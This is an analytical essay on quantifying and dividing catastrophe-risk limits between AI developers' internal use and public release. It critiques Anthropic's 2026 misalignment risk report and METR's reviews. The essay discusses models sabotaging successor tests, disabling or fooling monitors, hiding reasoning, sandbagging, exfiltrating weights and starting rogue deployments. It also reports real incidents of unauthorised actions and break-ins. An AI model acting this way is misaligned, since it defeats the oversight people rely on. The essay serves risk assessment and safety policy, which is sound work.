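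For misuse, a developer can subtract the risk that would exist without modern AI. For misalignment, there is usually no such risk to subtract, so the absolute and marginal figures are almost the same. The limits for internal use and public release can then both be stated as the percentage points of risk that the developer's models add, so it makes sense to compare them or add them together.

### Mean estimate or upper bound

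Two assessors can give the same central estimate of a risk but differ in how uncertain they are. The company therefore has to say whether the limit applies to the median, the mean or an upper bound such as the 95th percentile, which the assessor thinks the true risk has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

In the table, the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve in both cases. The assessor in the right-hand column is much less certain.

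| | 95th percentile is 10 times the median | 95th percentile is 100 times the median |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Mean | about 1 in 38,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Both assessors give the same upper bound, but the less certain one has a lower median and a higher mean. The mean is higher because most of it comes from a small chance that the risk is very large. A company that reported only medians would rank the case with more expected deaths as the safer one.

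The mean is therefore the best default for a limit on catastrophe. A 95% upper bound has the practical advantage that a company can meet it by learning more as well as by adding safeguards. The same limit would also be harder to meet for internal use wherever outside scrutiny is scarce and uncertainty is wider. But an upper bound doesn't account for how bad the remaining 5% of cases could be.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. The margin must allow for models that improve after assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and people who get round the safeguards. Developers often omit such a margin. But adding it to a mean that already reflects these possibilities would count the same uncertainty twice.

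### Harm that arrives later

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover only the direct effects of developing, deploying or using a model. It would count a death in an AI-assisted attack but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. That rule is workable for misuse by customers, but it could leave out indirect harms, such as a corrupted safety test, which are much of what people fear from internal use.

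A developer can include this harm by asking how much the internal event raises the probability of a later catastrophe. Let *s* be the chance that the event happens during a year of internal use. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a later catastrophe if it doesn't happen, and *p*₁ the chance if it does. The risk to count against internal use is

*s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Suppose an internal model has a 1% chance of sabotaging a test of its successor. Without sabotage, the successor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. With sabotage, the chance is 21 in 10,000, because the company releases the successor with a fault the test would have caught. Sabotage would therefore add 20 in 10,000 to the risk of catastrophe, and a 1% chance of sabotage adds 2 in 100,000.

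The same method works for harms that are only a step towards deaths. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. To compare that with a limit on deaths, someone has to estimate what the actor would do with the weapon. If one acquisition in ten led to 1,000 or more deaths, the increase would add 1 in 100,000 to the chance of that many deaths, which would count towards the limit. A company could instead set a limit on the chance of acquisition, which is easier to estimate, but that limit would have to be low enough to keep the risk of deaths within bounds.

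The risk from faster research needs a different comparison, because there may be no single harmful event. The developer would compare the chance of catastrophe if research continued at its old pace with the chance if internal models doubled that pace and safety work lagged behind. Both estimates would be little more than judgement, but leaving out the difference would treat it as zero.

When the company later decides whether to release the successor, it should again count the possibility that sabotage corrupted the tests, because it affects whether release is safe. But when the company adds up its risk over several years, it should count the same 2 in 100,000 only once.

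With these choices made, a developer could write its internal limit like this:

> The mean estimate of the probability that one year of internal use of all our models causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people must be at most 5 in 100,000. An event counts however much later it happens, but only if it would not have happened without that use.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. They show how a limit works and are not estimates for any real model.

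A developer accepts a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. It splits this risk equally between internal use and public release, so each has a limit *L* of 5 in 100,000 a year. The developer wants to know how often its model can take a seriously harmful action, such as disabling a monitor or giving someone working instructions for a weapon, without the risk exceeding *L*.

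Let *n* be the number of model runs in a year, *r* the average rate of seriously harmful actions per run, and *c* the chance that one such action becomes a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is *n* × *r* × *c*. When this number is small, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one. The tolerated rate is therefore

*r* = *L* / (*n* × *c*).

Internal use has 10 million runs and public use has 10 billion. But a harmful action inside the company is more likely to end in catastrophe, because the model may be able to reach the weights or the code of its successor. Most harmful answers to customers cause no harm, because the person loses interest, lacks the skill or gets caught.

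| | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per year, *L* | 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Runs per year, *n* | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Chance that a harmful action becomes a catastrophe, *c* | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Tolerated harmful actions per run, *L* / (*n* × *c*) | 5 in 100 million | 5 in 10 million |
| Tolerated harmful actions per year, *L* / *c* | 0.5 | 5,000 |
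| Tolerated chance of catastrophe per run, *L* / *n* | 5 in 1 trillion | 5 in 1,000 trillion |

The policy allows the model one seriously harmful action every two years inside the company and 5,000 a year among customers. Per run, the allowed rate of these actions is ten times lower internally. But the allowed chance of catastrophe per run is 1,000 times higher internally, because both settings have the same total limit and there are 1,000 times fewer internal runs. Either setting can therefore be correctly described as the stricter one, depending on which harm is compared.

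Internal use needs the lower rate of harmful actions only because *c* is 10,000 times higher there, which more than offsets the 1,000 times fewer runs. If *c* were 1,000 times higher, the tolerated rates would be equal. If it were 100 times higher, the public model would need to behave better than the internal one. How well an internal model must behave therefore depends largely on *c*, which in turn depends on the model's permissions.

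A developer can meet the limit by training the model to take fewer harmful actions or by making each one less dangerous. If removing the model's access to weights lowered the internal *c* tenfold, the tolerated rate would rise tenfold, to 5 in 10 million. If internal use grew to 100 million runs with the same permissions, the tolerated rate would fall to 5 in a billion. A company that automates more of its research each month would therefore have to keep making the model safer to stay at the same level of risk. It may also have difficulty demonstrating such a low rate.

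### Where the example breaks

The formula is easiest to apply if harmful actions happen independently and at a steady rate, like road accidents. Runs of one model are not independent because they share the same weights, so a flaw in one run is present in all of them.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw and, if it does, a 1% chance that the flaw causes a catastrophe during a year of internal use. The risk is 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000, which is twice the internal limit before adding any other danger. But there is a 99% chance that the flaw doesn't exist, in which case the developer would see nothing wrong however long it watched the model. Even if the flaw does exist, it may not show until the model has a good opportunity.

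The developer could in principle include the flaw in *r* by averaging over the possibility that it exists, but the developer would probably estimate *r* from past runs. Those runs all come from a single model that either has the flaw or doesn't, so ten million clean runs are not ten million independent samples.

Shared flaws also make it less useful to restrict the number of runs. A worse flaw might give every run a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a catastrophe. Over 10 million runs, a catastrophe would be almost certain. If the company cut its use by nine tenths, to 1 million runs, the chance would still be 63%, a reduction of little more than a third. Finding the flaw, or denying the model the permissions it needs to do damage, would help far more.

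One remedy is to split the internal limit of 5 in 100,000, for example into 2 in 100,000 for harmful actions that occur separately and 3 in 100,000 for flaws that all the runs share. The tolerated rate of separate actions would then fall from 5 to 2 in 100 million. If a shared flaw had a 1% chance of existing, the chance that it would cause a catastrophe in a year if it did exist could be at most 0.3%. To show that the model met the limit on shared flaws, the developer would need evidence about its motives or its lack of opportunity, and more clean runs could not replace that evidence.

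If staff and customers use the same model, a flaw that appears in one setting is a reason to raise the risk estimate for both.

### Splitting the total between the settings

An equal split is simple and hard to manipulate, but it is arbitrary. If the company counted release to selected customers as a third setting, the internal share would fall from a half to a third, even if its staff did nothing differently.

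*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* would divide the total acceptable risk, like a budget, among a model's capabilities according to expected benefits, strategic priorities and the model's intended focus. The same approach could divide it between settings. If public use brought four fifths of the benefit, it would get four fifths of the risk. But benefit is hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used company revenue as a stand-in, and warn that revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances. A company's strategic priorities are an even worse guide when other people bear the risk, since a developer racing to automate its research would allot a large share to internal use.

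A third way is to reduce risk wherever that costs least, following the earlier argument for a shared total. Suppose each setting starts with a risk of 8 in 100,000, and the total has to fall from 16 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. Each reduction of 1 in 100,000 costs $3 million for public release. For internal use, the first four reductions cost $1 million each, and any more cost $10 million each because they would slow research.

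| Way of splitting | Internal limit, in 100,000 | Public limit, in 100,000 | Cost of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5 | 5 | $12 million |
| By benefit (one fifth internal) | 2 | 8 | $24 million |
| By lowest cost | 4 | 6 | $10 million |

All three splits leave the public with the same total risk. Splitting by benefit costs $14 million more than the cheapest split, and in return the setting that benefits people less accounts for less of the risk. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would choose the cheapest split and spend the savings on further safeguards.

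But the cheapest split relies on the developer's own figures for costs and risks. A company that dislikes restrictions on its researchers could exaggerate their cost, and the calculation would then assign more of the risk to internal use. It seems best to let cost decide the split only within the ceiling argued for earlier, that the internal share never exceeds the public one. The cheapest split in the table satisfies that ceiling, but it might not have if internal safeguards had been the more expensive ones throughout.

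The company should also leave part of the total unallocated. Caputo and colleagues expect advanced AI to produce dangers that nobody has anticipated, and a developer that assigns its whole limit to known dangers has no room for new ones. Holding back a fifth of the total would reduce each equal share from 5 to 4 in 100,000.

### Adding up the developers

Suppose five developers each keep within 1 in 10,000 a year. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is

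1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰,

or about 0.5%. Each company could truthfully describe its yearly risk as one hundredth of one per cent, while the public faced a 1 in 200 chance over the decade of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. With ten developers it would be about 1 in 100.

The risks may not be independent, since developers use similar training methods and could produce models with similar flaws. Catastrophes would then be more likely to happen together, which would lower the chance of at least one but not the expected number. Competition could raise the total risk above the sum of what each company would have accepted alone, because if one company's internal models speed up its research, rivals may take more risk to keep up.

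Readers of *marginal risk is bs* argued about how much of the total risk one developer adds. One suggested that with three to ten frontier developers, each adds roughly a third to a tenth. Another replied with a case of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance. If those are chances of causing a catastrophe, the total is 99.2% with all three and 96% with two, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total. At such high probabilities, a catastrophe is likely whatever any one company does. If each chance is 1 in 10,000, more than one developer is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so each adds almost all of its own risk to the total. A company that claims its risk is small can't also argue that the risk hardly matters because others would cause the catastrophe anyway.

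Somebody would have to divide an industry limit among the companies and revise the shares when a new company entered. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Dividing the limit could greatly reduce the risk allowed from internal use. If five developers shared a total of 1 in 10,000 a year, each would have 1 in 50,000. Splitting that equally between internal use and public release would leave 1 in 100,000 for internal use. The model in the worked example would then be allowed one seriously harmful action inside the company every ten years, instead of one every two.

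## Estimate whether internal use stays within the limit

To confirm that it is within its limit, the developer in the worked example has to show that a year of internal use adds at most 5 in 100,000 to the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The fullest public attempt at such an estimate is the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It gives its conclusion as a word rather than a number, but it sets out the steps clearly enough to show which are weak.

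### How Anthropic divides the harm

The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026. Its misalignment section mostly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from these models' misaligned computations, after subtracting the harm that safeguards prevent. Apart from honest mistakes, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for its models.

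Anthropic then sorts the harm by what it knows about the misalignment and how widely the misalignment would show:

- Known misalignment is any that Anthropic has reason to believe exists, usually because it has seen examples.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would show across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would show only under narrow conditions, which tests could plausibly miss.

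For each of these, Anthropic multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity. The formula is true by definition, and it helps only if someone can measure the factors.

| Misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
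|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (Anthropic has seen examples) | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 2 covers misbehaviour that Anthropic has already observed. The company found this behaviour concerning but not catastrophic, because the models seemed to be trying too hard to do well at their tasks and showed no sign of hidden aims. Anthropic adds that a model holding back effort would be hard to detect. At the time of publication, the company had not reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

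Four arguments support Claim 3, that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier models with similar training did not show it. When researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, the misbehaviour was easy to spot. The training that Mythos 5 and Model 2 received was unlikely to produce it, and tests of their alignment did not find it. Anthropic believes each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the Hugging Face breach has reduced its confidence in the argument based on the deliberately trained model.

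Several weak arguments that a model is safe can add up to a strong one, but only if they can fail independently. Suppose the initial probability that a model is pervasively misaligned is 10%, and each argument rests on evidence that is three times as likely if the model is not misaligned as if it is. Four independent arguments reduce the probability to about 0.14%. If all four rest on the same assumption, they reduce it only to about 3.6%, roughly what a single argument would achieve.

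The arguments for Claim 4 are similar but weaker, since behaviour that appears only in rare conditions leaves less evidence. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that its current models are not capable enough to do so. Zvi thinks the claim is probably true but sees little support for it beyond Anthropic's experience.

Claim 5 assumes that a model would probably have to try several times to do serious harm inside the company, that some of those attempts would fall where Anthropic monitors, that the monitors would detect at least one, and that staff would then step in. If monitors had an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, they would catch at least one of ten attempts 89% of the time. The argument works poorly if the model waits for its best chance instead of trying often.

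Anthropic therefore treats irreversible harms separately, mainly a model copying out its weights or running unnoticed on the company's machines. It still thinks these harms will probably be prevented. Zvi is not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out, and sees no reason to assume the consequences would be mild if Model 2 did so. He also doubts that staff would recognise an early warning, because it might look like the minor misbehaviour they already put up with.

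He rejects Claim 6 outright. If a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody knows, the company's tests have failed badly, and the company is unlikely to have prevented harm from a problem it never noticed. Anthropic claims only that prevention is "somewhat likely". The harm in this row has no rating either, so nearly all the reassurance about pervasive misalignment comes from the judgement that it is very improbable.

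The total must also include harm from outside the eight pathways (Claim 7) and from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose (Claim 8). Anthropic rates both risks as low. Its argument about unlisted pathways is essentially that it tried hard to think of others. Zvi replies that a company's defences against eight dangers it had in mind are poor evidence about a ninth. The attack on Hugging Face supports his point because it did not fit the list well.

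### If a model can hide what it does

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate them and limit their harm. This claim has no cell in the table, but most of the other ratings depend on it. Anthropic often reasons that it looked for some kind of misalignment and didn't find it, which is good evidence only if the search would have detected a misaligned model.

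Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model has a severe flaw, and that tests would reveal the flaw 95% of the time if the model can't hide it. If the tests find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1 in 2,000. If the model can hide the flaw, and tests would reveal it only 10% of the time, the same result leaves the chance at about 1 in 110. Someone who is 90% sure that the model can't hide the flaw should estimate the chance at about 1 in 730. A 10% doubt about Claim 1 makes the remaining risk nearly three times higher than it would be with no doubt.

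Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models did poorly in tests of several skills that concealment requires: reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving incriminating steps out of what they wrote, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when it was safe to do so. Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but worries that a model good at concealment might also recognise a test and perform badly on purpose. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

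Some independent support comes from an experiment in which a METR researcher played a misaligned model and attacked Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but that monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very hard for current models, which do much of their thinking in writing. This defence lasts only as long as models need to write out their plans and developers can read and trust what they write.

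Even if Claim 1 is true, a company can miss misbehaviour that no model tried to hide. Anthropic found the break-ins from its cybersecurity tests only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to search old records. So an estimate needs separate figures for how well a model can conceal its actions and how thoroughly the company checks for misbehaviour.

### Staff use compared with customers' use

In Claim 5.4, Anthropic states that known or context-dependent misalignment is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use, because external use is likely to be lower in volume and more conservative.

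Customers far outnumber staff, so Anthropic's first reason presumably refers to the volume of use that matters for these pathways, such as research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government, and not to the number of conversations. The second reason fits that reading, because an outside organisation that gives a model narrow tasks and few permissions offers it less opportunity than a developer that lets it work on its own successor.

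In the same claim, Anthropic rates prevention of harm from external use as only "somewhat likely", against "likely" for internal use. That makes sense, since a company can read its own logs but often can't see what a model's actions lead to on a customer's systems. Suppose serious misaligned actions are a tenth as common outside the company as inside, but safeguards stop only 50% of the resulting harm outside, against 90% inside. If each action would do equal damage without safeguards, the external risk is half the internal risk.

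Anthropic's comparison supports the view that internal use accounts for most of the risk from misalignment, and Anthropic has no obvious interest in making its own practices look dangerous. But the comparison doesn't quantify the difference. To divide a total risk limit between internal use and public release, a developer would need to know whether the internal risk is twice as high or a thousand times as high. The comparison also excludes misuse, where customers are the greater concern.

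### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". In April, it assessed Claude Mythos Preview and called the risk very low "but higher than for previous models", adding that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August, it raised the rating to "low".

The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason, although its eight pathways do not deal directly with cyberattacks. Its formal argument still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. This was sensible, because if models have broken into real systems in ways nobody foresaw, arguments that did not account for this deserve less trust, even if none of their steps has changed.

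Zvi thinks the argument never supported "very low", because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total can't be lower than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium". He also found Anthropic's case less convincing than he had expected, assuming the company had presented its best arguments.

The method changed along with the rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 called the threat "sabotage" and began with expectations based on experience with earlier models and training. The August report puts covert capabilities first. The ratings "very low" and "low" are therefore not directly comparable, and the increase may partly reflect more dangerous models, partly better analysis and partly greater caution.

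A risk rating can also stay the same while the risk changes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi wrote about a successor that Anthropic released in November. He tentatively agreed that misalignment risk "remains 'low'", but complained that such ratings ultimately depend on an impression formed after gathering a lot of data. The newer model was moderately more capable, and if the risk had doubled since August, the rating might still have been "low".

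### How wide a range "low" could cover

According to Zvi's paraphrase, Section 2.5 of the August report defines when misalignment counts as coherent, pervasive, known, severe and so on, but doesn't attach a probability to "low" or "very low". He doesn't think these ratings have a strict definition. An earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had called sabotage risk "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic explained that this meant the models did not pose a "significant" risk, but "significant" is also undefined.

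Two people can accept every rating in Anthropic's table and still disagree widely about the total. The next table uses invented figures to compare two such readers. One uses "low" as people do in conversation, where a 10% chance of rain is low, and the other uses it as an engineer might for a dangerous machine. Both treat "high" as certain, read "harm" as the yearly chance of a catastrophe if nothing prevents it, and assume the worst where Anthropic gives no rating.

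| | Conversational reader | Engineering reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat low" | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 |
| "Low" | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Very low" | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Risk from known misalignment | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Risk from unknown pervasive misalignment | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1 million |
| Risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Total | about 1 in 43 | about 1 in 330,000 |

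The totals differ by a factor of nearly 8,000. The larger is more than 400 times the example limit of 5 in 100,000, and the smaller is about a seventeenth of it. Anthropic's staff would surely not describe a 1 in 43 yearly chance of catastrophe as low, so by "low" they probably mean something much closer to the smaller total. But because the limit falls between the two totals, we can't tell from the rating alone whether the company would meet it.

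A company could fix much of this by publishing a range next to each word, for example "low (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year)". The range would be a judgement and might be wrong, but readers could compare the estimate with a limit, compare one report with the next, and ask what the company's confidence is based on.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. A reviewer can consistently hold both views, because it may have other reasons, such as its own tests of what current models can do, for thinking they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In that case, the low rating has less evidence supporting it than a 186-page report suggests, and a flawed method that gives an acceptable answer for this year's models may not do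 so for the next ones.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but not whether Anthropic had left any out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback without altering their conclusions.

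More access can change what a reviewer finds. METR had extensive non-public data for its November review of the report's section on automated research. Anthropic had said the July models had not reached its early warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress due to automation. Here too, METR agreed that the risk was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed that threshold. A reviewer can therefore agree with a company's overall risk rating and still disagree about how close its models are to a warning threshold. The review covered a different danger, so it doesn't show that a deeper look at misalignment would find anything similar.

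### Four companies in one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, so it does not rely on one company's account of itself. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

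METR combined this information with its own tests and public sources to assess whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company and one public report covering all four. The study assessed companies rather than individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, not before each release.

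METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to rise substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

This need not conflict with Anthropic's rating of "very low" that February, because a small rogue deployment that staff can find and shut down is not a catastrophe. To apply the earlier formula for delayed harm, suppose there is a 5% yearly chance that a rogue deployment begins. If a fragile deployment adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe, the resulting risk is 5 in a million, a tenth of the example limit. If a robust one adds 1 in 100, the risk is 5 in 10,000, ten times the limit. A developer could therefore go from well within its limit to far over it if rogue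 deployments became more robust, even if its models attempted them no more often.

METR did not assign a probability to "plausibly", and it assessed only one route to catastrophe. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the study, lists indirect undermining of human control as outside the study's scope. The study also did not cover misuse by employees or harm after public release. It therefore can't support even a qualitative estimate of the total risk from internal use.

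The companies also influenced what the public could learn. Any company could have left silently before approving the use of its private information, and each could redact or anonymise details about itself. METR noted a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR disclosed all of this and stands by its findings. Unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the final report. But if only careful companies agree to take part, or stay to the end, the results will make the industry look safer than it is.

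### What a clean record can prove

A developer might hope to avoid these judgements by counting harmful actions. If its model has completed millions of runs without a seriously harmful action, the rate of such actions must be low, and the developer can use statistics to calculate an upper bound on it.

Let *r* be the true rate per run. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful action in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, which yields the bound already applied to laboratory infections:

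3 / *n*.

In the worked example, the limit is 5 runs with a seriously harmful action per 100 million internal runs. If the model completes 10 million runs, a full year of internal use, without such an action, the upper bound on the rate is 3 in 10 million, six times the limit. The developer would need 60 million clean runs, or six years of use, to bring the bound down to the limit, and would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

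A year without harmful actions is weak evidence that a model is within the limit, because a model over the limit could easily have such a year too. A model exactly at the limit would have a 61% chance of one, and a model that took harmful actions at twice the permitted rate would have a 37% chance.

The longer test, by contrast, would fail a model exactly at the limit 95% of the time, because 60 million runs would be expected to contain three harmful actions. To have a good chance of passing, a model must be far better than the limit requires. At a tenth of the permitted rate, it would pass about 74% of the time. If one harmful action occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer would need roughly 95 million runs in total.

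All this assumes that the developer notices every harmful action. If it notices only a fraction *d* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*d* × *n*). The 60 million runs become 120 million if *d* is one half, and 600 million if *d* is one tenth. The developer also has to estimate *d*, but it can't count the harmful actions it failed to notice.

A company's incident record can look cleaner than it is when a search misses something. Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins missed the January incident, and the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

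The incident rate calculated from these figures depends almost entirely on the choice of denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 in 100,000, more than 400 times the example limit. Four incidents in 481 million is about 8 in a billion, which is well below the limit, as is the 95% upper bound of about 2 in 100 million. The models' behaviour is the same in both calculations, but the larger set includes many transcripts of training and tests that have nothing to do with hacking, whereas all four incidents came from cybersecurity tests built by a single outside partner.

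The reviewer in the second stage was also a Claude model. A flaw shared by the company's models could lead one to misbehave and another to overlook it, and reviewing more runs would not solve this problem. If a model would misbehave only in a situation that arises once in a billion runs, 60 million clean runs will probably not include that situation. To learn how the model would act, a developer has to create the situation deliberately, and the model may recognise it as a test.

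### What judgement and pathway models can add

A pathway model breaks a catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each one. Its advantage over counting is that some steps are much easier to test than the whole. For example, staff can test monitors with staged sabotage attempts, since waiting for real ones would be unsafe. If the monitors catch all 300 staged attempts, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share they miss.

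Suppose separate evidence also shows that harmful attempts occur in at most 3 in 10 million runs, and that staff always stop an attempt once the monitors catch it. Multiplying the bounds gives at most 3 unstopped attempts per billion runs, well below the limit of 5 in 100 million. One year of runs and 300 staged attempts would then show that internal use stays within the limit, which six years of runs alone could barely show.

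As in Fouchier's estimate for his virus laboratory, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the steps fail independently. The staged attempts must also resemble real ones. Both conditions are doubtful. A model skilled enough to plan serious sabotage is also more likely to know how to avoid the monitors, so the monitors may most often miss the attempts that matter most. A careful developer would separately estimate the probability of events that defeat several safeguards at once, and treat the product of the individual steps' probabilities as optimistic.

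No test reveals a model's motives directly, so that step calls for expert judgement. The first decision to let staff use a new model also calls for judgement, since it comes before any record exists. Anthropic now holds a review at that point. Zvi reports that it is much shorter than the review before public release, consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and relies largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. For Model 2, the company began with limited use in places with better controls. Zvi welcomes the review but suggests that the main one should come before wide internal use, if that use poses the greatest danger.

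Experts often disagree about these risks, and how a company combines their estimates can determine whether internal use falls within the limit. Suppose three assessors put the yearly risk at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, a fifth of the example limit. The mean is about 1 in 3,000, nearly seven times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the highest estimate. If the limit applies to the mean, the two lower estimates can't offset the highest one, so the company has to find out whether that assessor knows something the others don't.

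Anthropic reports that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood for the dangers of automated research. Outsiders would learn more if it published the range of its staff's estimates, with reasons, than if it published a single agreed word. Estimates will also have to rely more on judgement as tests become less informative. The August report acknowledges lower confidence in one of its judgements about Model 2 because, as Axios quotes it, the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

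### The evidence that comes after release

Public release produces evidence much faster. In the worked example, the limit for a public model was seriously harmful actions in 5 of every 10 million runs. By the 3/*n* rule, 6 million runs without such actions would be enough to show that the model is within this limit. At 10 billion runs a year, customers produce that many in a little over five hours.

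The limit allows 5,000 harmful actions a year, so in practice the record would include some. The developer can instead estimate the rate from samples of use and watch whether it rises. Customers put the model in situations its designers did not anticipate, which is the best way to expose misalignment that depends on context. People harmed by a model can complain to someone other than its developer.

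The evidence that arrives quickly shows how often harmful actions occur, but not how often they lead to catastrophe. The example assumed that one harmful action in 100 million becomes a catastrophe after release, and no amount of ordinary use could confirm that figure. A developer may also never learn what a customer did with a dangerous answer. To estimate the risk of misuse, the developer still has to model who wants to cause mass harm and what stops them, just as it has to model motives and permissions inside the company.

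Some evidence from public release can improve the internal estimate. If staff use the same model as customers, and customers have used it for a long time without seeing a certain kind of misbehaviour, that misbehaviour is less likely inside the company too. But public use doesn't show how a model behaves when it can change its successor's training code, because customers never give it that opportunity. For a model the company hasn't released, there is no evidence from customers, so the developer has to rely on staged tests, partial records and the judgement of people who want to use it.

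## Compare the limits that companies and laws apply

Before its staff start using a new model, a developer must satisfy its own safety policy and any laws on frontier AI. These rules prescribe tests, safeguards and reports, but they seldom set a limit on the risk of catastrophe. An outsider can still learn something about a developer's tolerance for risk by comparing what it must do before internal use with what it must do before public release.

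METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes features shared by companies' policies, such as conditions for halting development and a timetable for testing a model during training and before and after deployment. The timetable shows whether a company has to test a model before its staff use it or only before release.

### When OpenAI requires safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe harm, defines two levels of dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan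 to release the model.

This rule is less strict for internal use of a High model than for its release. Suppose such a model would pose a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk without safeguards, and staff use it for eight weeks before release. The risk over those weeks is about 1 in 6,500, three times the limit that the worked example allowed for a whole year of internal use. This rule alone would not have required OpenAI to reduce that risk before staff used the model, though the company may well have used safeguards anyway.

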